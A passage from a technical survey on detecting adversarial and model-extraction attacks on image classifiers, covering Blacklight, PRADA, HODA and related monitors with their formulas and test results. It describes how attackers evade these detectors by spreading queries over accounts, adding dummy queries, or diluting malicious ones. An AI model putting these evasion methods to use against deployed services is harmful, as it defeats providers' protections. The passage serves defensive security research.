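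The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so all points on the same sphere have the same density, and even a perfect density score could not distinguish them.

The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones without finding an error. They then found errors by using the network's gradient to move a point, rescaling it after every step to keep it on its sphere. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

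Geometry accounts for the short distance. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The way to keep errors as far as possible from typical points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but a cap that holds even 1% of the surface has to extend almost to the equator. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than about

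Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million gives only 0.23. Reducing the errors by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the distance.

For these data, Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples have no feature that would reveal tampering. The claim by Grosse and colleagues that adversarial examples have a different distribution could still hold. A large batch of errors would differ from a random batch, because every error would come from the small region where the classifier is wrong. To recognise a single error, though, a detector would have to locate that region, and that information could be used to correct the classifier instead.

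Real images may not behave like the spheres. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force the errors on MNIST to be so close. Even on the spheres, the classifier described in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) makes almost no errors, natural or adversarial, after training on a modest amount of data.

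### When foreign data look more likely

Another weakness is that a provider doesn't know the true density of its customers' queries and has to estimate it with a model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) studied neural networks that learn to assign a likelihood to any image. Networks trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flagged low likelihood would have rated the house numbers as more normal than the kind of images the networks were trained on. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned low-level statistics instead of what the images show. They found that one type of network would have this problem whatever its parameter values.

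A simple bell curve can produce the same effect. Suppose normal data have 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the mean, and r² is about 100 for a typical item. If some foreign data have the same mean but half the spread, their r² is about 25, so their density under the model is e^37.5, or about 20 million billion, times that of a typical normal item.

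A detector could catch these items by flagging densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In normal data, r² has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14, so a value of 25 is more than five standard deviations below average. Nalisnick and colleagues also note that other metrics and training methods can make such models useful for detection. But an attacker who knows the detector checks r² can aim for an altered input with an r² of 100, much as the search on the spheres kept every point at its original radius.

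### How to test a detector

Recent guidance recommends attacking the detector as well as the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks, and they recommend testing every defence against strong adaptive attacks. Their guidance is voluntary, but papers on new detectors have adopted the same principle. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026) says that an evaluation must include attacks that take the detector into account.

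*Learning to Verify* gives the most specific advice, which is to attack each detector directly, check that every alteration to an input stays within the allowed size, and report how often the attack succeeds. The success rate matters because a weak attack can produce a high detection rate. Suppose an adaptive attack on 100 pictures fools the classifier only ten times, and the detector flags nine of the ten. The detection rate is 90%, but a better attack might fool the classifier 80 times and escape the detector in 40 of those cases.

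An attack can also fail because the defence makes the gradient uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. The search then gets stuck even though undetected adversarial examples exist nearby. *Learning to Verify* recommends using several different attacks and diagnostic checks to distinguish gradient masking from real robustness.

*SoK* (2025) covers defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, but most of its advice applies equally to outlier detectors. It recommends always testing against an adaptive attacker, and notes that researchers don't always do so. It also recommends repeating each experiment and reporting the average and standard deviation, giving competing defences the same amount of tuning, and measuring running time and the model's behaviour when nobody is attacking it. For an outlier detector, that last measurement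 would include the false-positive rate.

Tramèr also asks researchers to publish the share of pictures on which a detector fails at a stated distance, counting both rejected clean pictures and undetected attacks. He asks for this because an AUC alone can't be compared with the results for robust classifiers.

### Attacks prepared in private

An attacker who has the weights of both the model and the detector can run the entire search for an adversarial input on their own computer. The provider receives only the finished input, so a stateful detector, which compares each query with earlier ones, has no sequence of attempts to examine.

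Some attackers can craft adversarial inputs without the target model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers prepare adversarial examples on a group of other models, without querying the target, and rely on them to fool the target too. This works less reliably than attacking the target directly, and an attacker who has never seen the detector can't check whether an input will pass it. Attackers who refine an input using the target's answers also have to send their failed attempts to the provider.

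## Can the search for an adversarial input be seen in a sequence of queries?

An attacker who refines an adversarial image on a live service has to send the failed attempts too, so a stateful detector can look for signs of the search in the queries it has stored.

### Why attackers send near-copies

An attacker who can't see the model's internals has to estimate the gradient by altering the picture slightly and checking whether the answer changes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, consider services that return only a label. Most small alterations don't change the label, so the attacker has to send many of them. By default, the NES attack sends 50 slightly different copies around each of four points, or 200 queries, to estimate a single gradient. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture of the class the attacker wants and moves towards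 the original in small steps, staying close to the boundary between classes.

Even if each query in an attack looks normal on its own, the queries together are a collective anomaly, because few people ask a service to classify the same picture hundreds of times with slightly different pixels. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight such attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the average distance between benign images.

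### Distance from an account's earlier queries

The detector that Chen and colleagues built keeps a separate history for each account. It handles each new image as follows:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the image into an embedding of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 nearest embeddings among the account's earlier queries.
3. It averages the 50 distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm. The provider can then close the account and clear its history.

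The encoder is necessary because attackers can easily increase the distance between raw pixels. Shifting a picture slightly changes many pixel values but not what the picture shows. The researchers trained the encoder to minimise

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of an image and a transformed copy of it, e₃ and e₄ are the embeddings of two different images, and m is a fixed margin. The first term pulls copies together, and the second pushes different images apart until they are at least m from each other.

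This toy version uses five neighbours instead of 50, and an invented threshold of 1.5:

| New query | Distances to the five nearest earlier queries | Average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new holiday photograph | 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 3.4 | No |
| A photograph the customer has sent once before | 0, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 | 3.1 | No |
| The latest of many attempts on one picture | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes |

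Averaging lets a customer send the same photograph twice without triggering an alarm. It also prevents the real detector from raising an alarm until an account has sent at least 50 queries.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training set, or about 50 of 50,000 images, if the whole set were sent as queries in random order. These are unrelated photographs, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag a customer who uploads 200 pictures of the same wedding.

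Both attacks succeeded every time because the researchers let the attacker continue after each alarm. But NES needed an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, and the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. If the provider closed an account at each alarm, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial image. Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, so the detector reacted almost as soon as it had 50 earlier queries to compare with.

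The researchers also tried attacks that hide the similarity between queries. The most effective attack still set off 97 alarms, compared with 12 when the detector measured distance between raw pixels instead of embeddings.

None of this stops an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. The classifier in these tests was 92% accurate, so such an attacker could expect to find an error after trying about 13 ordinary images.

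### Blacklight's fingerprints

Keeping a separate query history for each account fails against an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts, so Blacklight compares each query with a single store of queries from all accounts. This comparison has to be very fast. Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds to check one query when Li and colleagues pooled a million small images in it.

Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

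1. It adds a secret random offset to each colour value and rounds the result coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most very small changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping pieces of 20 values, each starting one place after the last. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 pieces.
3. It hashes each piece. A hash function turns data into a number that looks random. The same piece always gives the same number, while a piece that differs in even one value gives an unrelated number.
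4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It raises an alarm if more than 25 of these numbers also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Keeping the highest numbers samples the same pieces from similar images. If an attacker changes one colour value by enough to survive the rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 pieces change, which on average affects only about 0.3 of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. The attacker can't predict which pieces will supply those numbers, because the hash also uses a secret value.

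In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) calculated an upper bound on the chance that two images match. If D of their N pieces differ, the chance is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50)

where the sum runs over k from 26 to 50, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is less than one in a million if 80% of the pieces differ, and very close to 1 if 20% differ. In the researchers' tests, actual match rates stayed close to the bound.

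The provider refuses each flagged query instead of closing the account. A customer whose query is wrongly flagged then loses one answer, and an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts.

The 2022 tests of Blacklight covered eight attacks on four image classifiers, with 500 or 1,000 runs of each combination. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. Detection took an average of eight queries or fewer for seven of the attacks, and 18 to 42 for the slower Boundary Attack. HSJA, a faster relative of the Boundary Attack, always succeeded on CIFAR-10 when there was no defence, after an average of 1,205 queries. Blacklight flagged 97.1% of HSJA's queries. When the service refused all flagged queries, none of the eight attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

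The method can also work on text. Li and colleagues replaced each word of a film review with its embedding and made a fingerprint from the resulting numbers. Blacklight detected three attacks on a text classifier after an average of two queries each, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%. Stateful defences that predate *MalProtect* (2023) did worse on malware. The paper reports that attackers evaded them more than 60% of the time in most cases, compared with at most about 18% for its own detector.

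Blacklight and similar defences had lower detection rates in later adaptive tests, including those in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023).

### Natural near-duplicates

Ordinary users also send near-copies. Someone may upload several shots of the same view, and a security camera may send almost the same picture every few seconds. To see how often this causes false alarms, Li and colleagues collected 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of them on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It flagged 1.74% of frames from videos of celebrities. A standard perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to match altered copies of an image, flagged more than 10% of the photographs and 67% of the frames.

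These rates exclude exact duplicates, which the researchers removed first. In the video test, 33,227 of the 587,137 frames were identical to others. If Blacklight had flagged those too, the rate would have been about 7.3%. A provider could reasonably exempt exact repeats, since they usually give an attacker no new information.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how many attack queries such a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate. Their simplest model reduces a query to a point on a line. The detector rounds each point to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query rounded to the same one. Natural queries scatter around whole numbers, one query to each, and cause a false alarm if they stray too far. The attacker takes a natural query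 and adds random noise with standard deviation β. The detection rate is then at most

1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − α)

where α is the false-positive rate and Φ is the normal distribution function. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 95% for β = 0.25, 69% for β = 0.5 and 39% for β = 1. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10% raises the middle figure only to 71%, so the size of the attacker's steps matters much more here than the false alarms the provider is willing to accept.

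The researchers also proved a more general result for detectors that measure distance between features. The detection rate can't exceed the probability that the attacker's change is shorter than

R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

where M is the average distance between natural queries, and K_U and K_L are the most and the least that the features stretch the distance between two images. R is larger when ordinary queries are far apart or when the provider accepts more false alarms.

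In practice this limit is very loose. The attack steps that Li and colleagues measured were at least 20 times smaller than the average distance between benign images, so the formula would allow almost perfect detection. It restricts the detector only when attackers take far larger steps. The average may also barely reflect the video frames and repeated photographs that cause real false alarms, because these can be a small share of all image pairs.

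Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints used by Blacklight and by PIHA, a detector based on perceptual hashing, on random samples of a million images. For both detectors, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms. The trade-off was worse when the attacker took larger steps, but larger steps also give the attacker a poorer estimate of the gradient.

### Patterns in the answers

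Similarity alone can't distinguish an attacker's queries from a security camera's stills, but the model's answers might. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) first collects groups of similar queries using a method like Blacklight's with a looser threshold. It then takes the label the model gave the first query in a group and tracks the model's probability for that label over the rest. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. The researchers expect it to vary without a pattern for camera stills.

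They check for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, which uses the statistic

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between values k places apart, and the sum runs over the chosen values of k. With 15 queries and k = 1 only, a correlation of 0.7 gives a Q of about 8.9. A sequence with no pattern would produce a value that high about 0.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 gives a Q of about 0.18, which chance would equal or exceed about 67% of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this figure is below 2.5%.

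For the main test, the researchers inserted the first 50 queries of each attack sequence into a stream of 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. These are the averages over five attacks:

| Detector | Data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 31% |
| | ImageNet | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 0% |
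| | ImageNet | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| | ImageNet | 100% | 6% |

The detection rates here are the share of attack queries detected, not the share of whole attacks. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which made up 29% of the benign images. Its false-positive rate is far higher than the 1.74% for celebrity videos, probably because a fixed camera records the same background all day. The paper defines the false-positive rate in two ways, so its figures are more useful for comparing the detectors than for predicting how many alarms a real service would have.

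The researchers also shuffled the stills, which would have removed any gradual change in the answers, such as at nightfall. In a separate test they kept the stills in order, and their detector raised no false alarms on sequences of 50, though it might on longer recordings. The extra check also makes their detector slower to react than Blacklight. Their detector needs at least 15 similar queries, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

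Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstood an adaptive attack that had worked against earlier detectors. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026) examines several defences whose designers claim 100% robustness, and calls this an extraordinary assertion that needs thorough evaluation.

### Storage and privacy

Storing the queries is fairly cheap. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute when Chen and colleagues made their estimate, so a customer who used the full allowance for 100 hours would send 10.8 million images. They estimated that the embeddings of those images would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider at most $0.14 a month. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes. A service that received 300 million images a day, about as many as Facebook's moderation systems were processing, would therefore need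 roughly 480 gigabytes to store each day's fingerprints. Checking a small image against a million stored fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 50 milliseconds to run the classifier.

A provider with limited storage has to clear old queries, which lets a patient attacker start again. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who stopped at each refusal and waited until Blacklight's store was cleared. If the provider cleared the store once a day, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would take an average of 1,092 days, or about three years.

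A shared store can also reveal what other customers have sent. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that anyone with a copy of an image can upload it to a service protected by Blacklight and see whether the service refuses it. A refusal means someone has already sent that image or one very like it. In the paper's tests, this check was right every time. Storing hashes instead of images doesn't prevent the leak, because the information comes from the refusal. Exempting exact repeats wouldn't prevent it either, since the service would still refuse a slightly altered copy. Keeping a separate history for each account would stop one customer's queries from affecting another's answers, but the provider would lose its protection against attackers who use many accounts.

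## Can one account's queries reveal that it is copying a model?

The detectors in the previous section look for many near-copies of one picture, but someone copying a whole model needs varied queries to learn how it labels every kind of input. A monitor for model extraction therefore checks how queries are distributed, usually with a separate record for each account.

### What the queries have to achieve

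*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims an attacker may have when training a substitute on a model's answers. A thief wants the substitute to be accurate on the model's task. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants it to give the same answers as the model, including the mistakes, so that adversarial examples made on the substitute will also fool the model.

For either aim, an attacker would do best to query the model with many inputs like those it was trained on. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has few or none of these and must rely on synthetic images or real images of other things, both of which can leave a statistical trace.

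One well-known synthetic attack generates its queries from a few real images. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker might start with ten real images of each digit, or 100 in total, and train a substitute model on the classifier's answers. The attacker then makes an altered copy of every image with one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each pixel by a tenth of the brightness scale. These copies lie closer to the boundaries between classes, where the answers are more informative. The attacker sends them to the classifier, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each round doubles the number of images, so ten rounds bring the total to 102,400.

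The distances between an account's queries can reveal that it is copying a model. If an attacker creates a new query by changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1, the new image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, whatever the digit looks like. Thousands of queries made this way will therefore be almost exactly the same distance from an earlier one, which is unlikely to happen with real handwriting.

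### A test on the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a monitor that looks for this trace. It has no model of what a normal query looks like, and considers only how each query relates to the same client's earlier ones. For each new query:

1. The model assigns the query to a class.
2. The monitor measures the distance from the query to every member of a reference set, which holds some of the client's earlier queries in that class. It records the smallest distance. For images, this is the straight-line distance between pixel values. The first query in a class starts the reference set and has no distance to record.
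3. If the smallest distance is above a cut-off, the query joins the reference set. The cut-off is the mean of the distances recorded for the set's members minus one standard deviation, and it can rise but never fall. This keeps near-duplicates out, so the set grows more slowly than the client's history.
4. The smallest distances for all classes go into one list. Once the list has more than 100 entries, the monitor sets aside any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution.
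5. If the test statistic is below a threshold δ, the monitor raises an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues compared three tests of normality and chose the Shapiro–Wilk test because it separated benign queries from attacks most clearly. Its statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect how a normal sample of that size would be spaced. W is close to 1 for a normal sample and lower for other shapes.

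For five values, the constants are about −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. Suppose a benign client's distances are 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The numerator is (0.665 × 6 + 0.241 × 2)² ≈ 20.0 and the denominator is 20, so W is about 0.999. If an attacker's distances are 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 and 10, W is 22.9 / 41.5, or about 0.55, so a threshold of 0.95 would separate the two clients.

### How well the test performed

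The researchers protected two classifiers, one for MNIST's handwritten digits and one for GTSRB's 43 classes of German road signs. They simulated 30 benign clients, each sending 6,000 images. Some clients sent images from the same collection as the model's training data, some sent American postal digits or Belgian road signs, and some sent random pixels. In five separate tests, the researchers imitated a car approaching a road sign by sending runs of 30 photographs of the same sign, taken at decreasing distances.

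They tested four attacks. The first was the gradient-step attack described above. The second takes larger steps towards randomly chosen classes, and the third shifts an image's colours at random. The fourth uses no real images and searches along lines between random points. This is how many queries each attacker had sent when the monitor raised an alarm:

| Model and threshold | False-positive rate | Gradient steps | Larger steps | Colour shifts | Line search |
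|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 130 | not tested | 5,560 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out the approaching car | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to calculated ones. With ten real images per class, the switch came after 100 queries for digits and 430 for road signs. The line-search attacker sent random images for its first 5,000 queries, so its alarm came late. Juuti and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because that attack was very poor at copying neural networks.

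An attacker can learn a lot about the model before even an early alarm. Using only the 100 real digits and carefully chosen training settings, the researchers built a substitute whose agreement score with the original was 82.9%. Another 102,300 synthetic queries raised this to 97.9%. The road-sign model was harder to copy, with a score of 32.0% after the real images and at most 62.5% after about 110,000 queries.

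The false-positive rates are the share of 50-query blocks that contained at least one false alarm. A client who sends 6,000 queries sends 120 blocks, so a rate of 0.6% per block would give about half of these clients at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent and evenly spread. They probably weren't evenly spread, because the simulated car accounted for many of them.

After an alarm, the provider can refuse the client's queries. Juuti and colleagues also suggest returning the second or third most likely label, so that the attacker unknowingly trains the substitute model on wrong answers. A false alarm would then give a benign customer wrong labels, which would be especially serious if the customer were using the model to drive a car.

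### Why should ordinary distances be normal?

The normality test is based on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution. Pixel values are also bounded. Juuti and colleagues expected a benign client's queries to be distributed in "a natural and consistent manner", and therefore expected the distances between them to be close to normally distributed.

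This is an assumption about customers, and the geometry supports it only loosely. Photographs aren't random points in a cube. The monitor also uses the distance from each query to its nearest predecessor, not the distance between two random queries, and the smallest of many normal values is not normally distributed. This nearest distance also tends to shrink as the reference set grows. The assumption can still be accurate enough for some services, which is why the provider has to set δ from examples of benign traffic.

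The monitor can mistake the approaching car for an attacker. Photographs from one approach are close to one another and far from those of other signs, so the distances are much more scattered than they would be in a normal distribution. At δ = 0.94, the value at which the monitor caught every attack on the road-sign model, it raised many false alarms on this client. The researchers concluded that their monitor may not be reliable in every setting.

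Later tests by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes also matters. The threshold they used for this monitor was 0.973 for sequences of 500 benign images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.550 for sequences of the same length from CIFAR-100, which has 100. With 100 classes, 500 queries provide about five images per class, so each early distance compares an image with only one or two others in its class.

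Attackers can also exploit the assumption by making the distances between their own queries look normally distributed. This happened by coincidence when the attack with larger steps was used on road signs, because its step size matched the usual distance between benign images. An attacker could also add dummy queries to fill in the missing parts of the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 gradient-step queries against the digit model would take at least 14,274 dummy queries. Across attacks and models, their estimates ranged from three to ten dummy queries per useful query.

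These are lower bounds, because the researchers simulated only the distances, not the images that would produce them. When they tried to make dummy images from random noise, or from natural images with noise added, the distances formed a second peak instead of filling the gap. Checking each candidate before sending it worked for about 50 images, but after that they had to try thousands to find one that fitted. An attacker with several accounts can evade detection more easily, because the monitor never compares queries from different clients.

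### Copying a model with ordinary photographs

The distance test depends on the attacker making synthetic queries. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, a follow-up by a team that included all four PRADA researchers, tested an attack that makes none. In this attack, known as Knockoff nets, the attacker sends natural photographs from a public collection, without needing to know what the model is for. The researchers sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each of five classifiers and trained a substitute on the probabilities that came back:

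| What the model classifies | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech, 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| CUBS, 200 species of bird | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Retina scans, five grades of disease | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Road signs, 43 types | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The result for road signs is surprising because ImageNet's labels include none of the road-sign classes. The model still assigns probabilities to a photograph of a dog or a sofa, and those probabilities contain information about how it classifies images in general.

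The attack was easier because the substitute and the original both started from networks already trained on ImageNet, and because the service returned a probability for every class. When the original was instead a small road-sign network trained from scratch, with 91.5% accuracy, the copy reached only 54.5%. In a separate test where the service returned only a label, the accuracy of the bird classifier's copy fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, though the road-sign classifier's copy lost less than one percentage point.

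Photographs from a public collection have no artificial spacing, but most of them look unlike the images a specialised service normally receives. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish the model's own kind of data from ImageNet photographs. It caught 99% of the attacker's queries to the retina and road-sign models while flagging 1% of benign ones. For the bird model, it caught 93% of the attacker's queries and flagged 7% of benign ones. Results were nearly the same when the attacker used OpenImages, a public collection that the detector had not been trained on.

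On Caltech, the detector caught 63% of the attacker's queries and flagged 44% of the benign ones, which makes it useless in practice. Caltech covers everyday objects, and 42% of its labels also appear in ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance, used in earlier sections to detect adversarial images, also did poorly on Caltech. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 99% of the ImageNet queries sent to the retina model, 12% of those sent to the bird model and 5% of those sent to the Caltech model. A test for out-of-place images is of very little use to a provider whose customers may legitimately send pictures of anything.

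The detector also judges each query on its own, so using several accounts doesn't help the attacker. But the provider has to train it on examples of foreign images. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, call this requirement unrealistic because it assumes access to the attacker's data. The OpenImages result partly answers that objection, at least for attackers who use broad collections of photographs.

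Atli and colleagues found no defence against an attacker who collects images of the subject the model classifies. Anyone who knows that a service identifies birds can download unlabelled photographs of birds, and data vendors sell images of many other subjects. Such queries would produce the best copy and would be "virtually undetectable", because they have the same content as benign queries. The researchers consider this limit inherent to all methods that look for data outside the normal distribution.

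### What later monitors measure

Later monitors are designed to detect both attackers who use synthetic images and those who use foreign photographs. They differ mainly in what they measure.

Pal and colleagues' monitor, VarDetect, uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the account's last 100 queries with the model's training data. It compares compressed versions of the images instead of their pixels. To compress them, it uses a variational autoencoder, a network that maps each image to a distribution over lists of 32 numbers. The researchers trained this network to place normal images around 0 on every number and copies of them with added noise around 5. They hoped that other strange images would also land nearer to the noisy group, so the monitor needs no examples of attacks.

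The tests of the monitor used pictures of clothing, road signs and house numbers. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, all three types of attack raised an alarm on all three data sets, and the benign users did not. At 0.25, benign users who sent pictures of types of clothing or road signs missing from the training data also raised an alarm. At 1.0, the monitor missed the attacker who sent ImageNet photographs to the road-sign and house-number models. The results show only whether an alarm occurred, so they don't give a false-positive rate across many users.

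When the researchers blocked each attacker at a threshold of 0.25, the accuracy of a road-sign model copied using natural photographs fell from 93.96% to 6.74%. Blocking was less effective against attackers who altered real images of the kind the model classifies. Their copy of the clothing classifier still reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without the monitor.

An attacker can dilute suspicious queries with ordinary ones. The monitor caught most attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious, but missed them when 5% were. To stay at 5%, an attacker who needs 100,000 malicious queries has to send two million in total. Pal and colleagues also tried to disguise the malicious queries, using full knowledge of the autoencoder, and failed at every setting. They tried only one method, repeated FGSM steps, so this is weak evidence that disguise is impossible.

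In *SEAT* (2021), Zhang, Chen and Wagner look for similar queries from the same account. According to Zhao and colleagues, the detector uses a similarity encoder and is based on the idea that extraction queries often differ from benign ones in how similar they are to one another. The method resembles the one Chen and colleagues used to detect adversarial searches, and it suits attacks that make many altered copies of a few starting images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that it does not work against an attacker who sends dissimilar natural photographs.

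The HODA monitor measures how difficult each query is for the model. The provider saves copies of the classifier at several stages of its training. When a query arrives, every copy labels it, and the query's difficulty is the earliest stage after which the label no longer changes. The provider doesn't need to know the correct label. For example, an image that five successive copies label "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog" settles at the second stage, while one labelled "cat, dog, cat, ship, dog" settles only at the fifth, so it counts as more difficult.

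Images like the training data tend to be easy, while the attackers' images in these tests were mostly of medium or high difficulty. After a set number of queries, HODA measures the distance between the account's histogram of difficulty and the normal one, defined as 1 minus their correlation. Suppose that, of 100 normal images, 80 settle at the first stage and 8, 5, 4 and 3 at the next four. A benign user with counts of 74, 10, 7, 5 and 4 has a distance of less than 0.001, while an attacker with 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30 has a distance of about 1.5. In the CIFAR-10 test with five saved copies, the threshold was 0.044.

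Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also ran their monitor against the two earlier ones, with 10,000 simulated benign users and 10,000 simulated attackers of each type. These are the detection rates for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Monitor | Queries seen | Gradient steps | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Photographs from TinyImageNet | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
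| | 500 | 96.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% | 0.15% |
| | 500 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% | 0.13% |
| HODA, 11 saved copies | 50 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

The distance test almost never detected the photograph queries, as Atli and colleagues had expected. VarDetect detected them only with more queries, although its AUC for TinyImageNet was already 94% at 100 queries. The threshold was set at the most extreme value among benign samples, so few users triggered alarms even when the ranking was good.

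HODA's near-perfect figures depend on simulated benign users who sent random images from the same test collection that set the normal histogram. A real customer might use a model only for pictures that people find hard to label, or might own a poor camera, and would then have the same kind of histogram as an attacker. HODA also has to run five or 11 classifiers on every query instead of one. It stores only a short list of counts for each account, while PRADA had to keep 471 of an account's 500 images in the same comparison.

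Dilution can also work against HODA. In the tests, the attacker had 1,000 normal images to mix in and reused them when they ran out. When 90% of queries were normal, so that the attack took ten times as many queries, HODA still caught most types of attack after seeing enough queries. The exception was the attack that sent natural photographs to the CIFAR-10 model, which HODA did not catch reliably even after 4,000 queries.

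Account-aware distribution discrepancy, a method from 2025, makes the comparison class by class. It represents each class as a normal distribution of the model's features and adds up how far an account's queries depart from the distributions of the classes they fall into. An account whose queries cover the classes in ordinary proportions can still stand out if, for example, the features of its pictures labelled "truck" are far from those typical of that class.

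*SAME* (2023) scores each query separately, so it needs no account history but can't use the relations between queries that PRADA and SEAT rely on. It hides parts of each query image, and a masked autoencoder trained on the protected model's own training images fills them in, which it should do badly for unfamiliar images. A second network labels the reconstructed image, and the anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how far the prediction has shifted. The method needs neither examples of unfamiliar images nor access to the protected model's internals, and *SAME* reports better detection than earlier methods across several types of attack.

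All of these monitors would have trouble flagging the bird photographs that Atli and colleagues describe. Fresh, unaltered photographs of birds are as likely as any customer's pictures to be normally spaced, easy to classify and easy to reconstruct. The number of queries may still reveal the attacker, and a provider can also compare whole periods of traffic, but neither method relies on the content of one account's queries.

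### A limit on monitors that only watch queries

An attacker who has to send ordinary-looking queries may learn more slowly, because the most informative queries are often strange. Karchmer (2022) asks whether a provider could use this to prove that a defence is secure. He considers any defence that tries to detect extraction by statistically analysing a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it detects and stops clients who are extracting the model.

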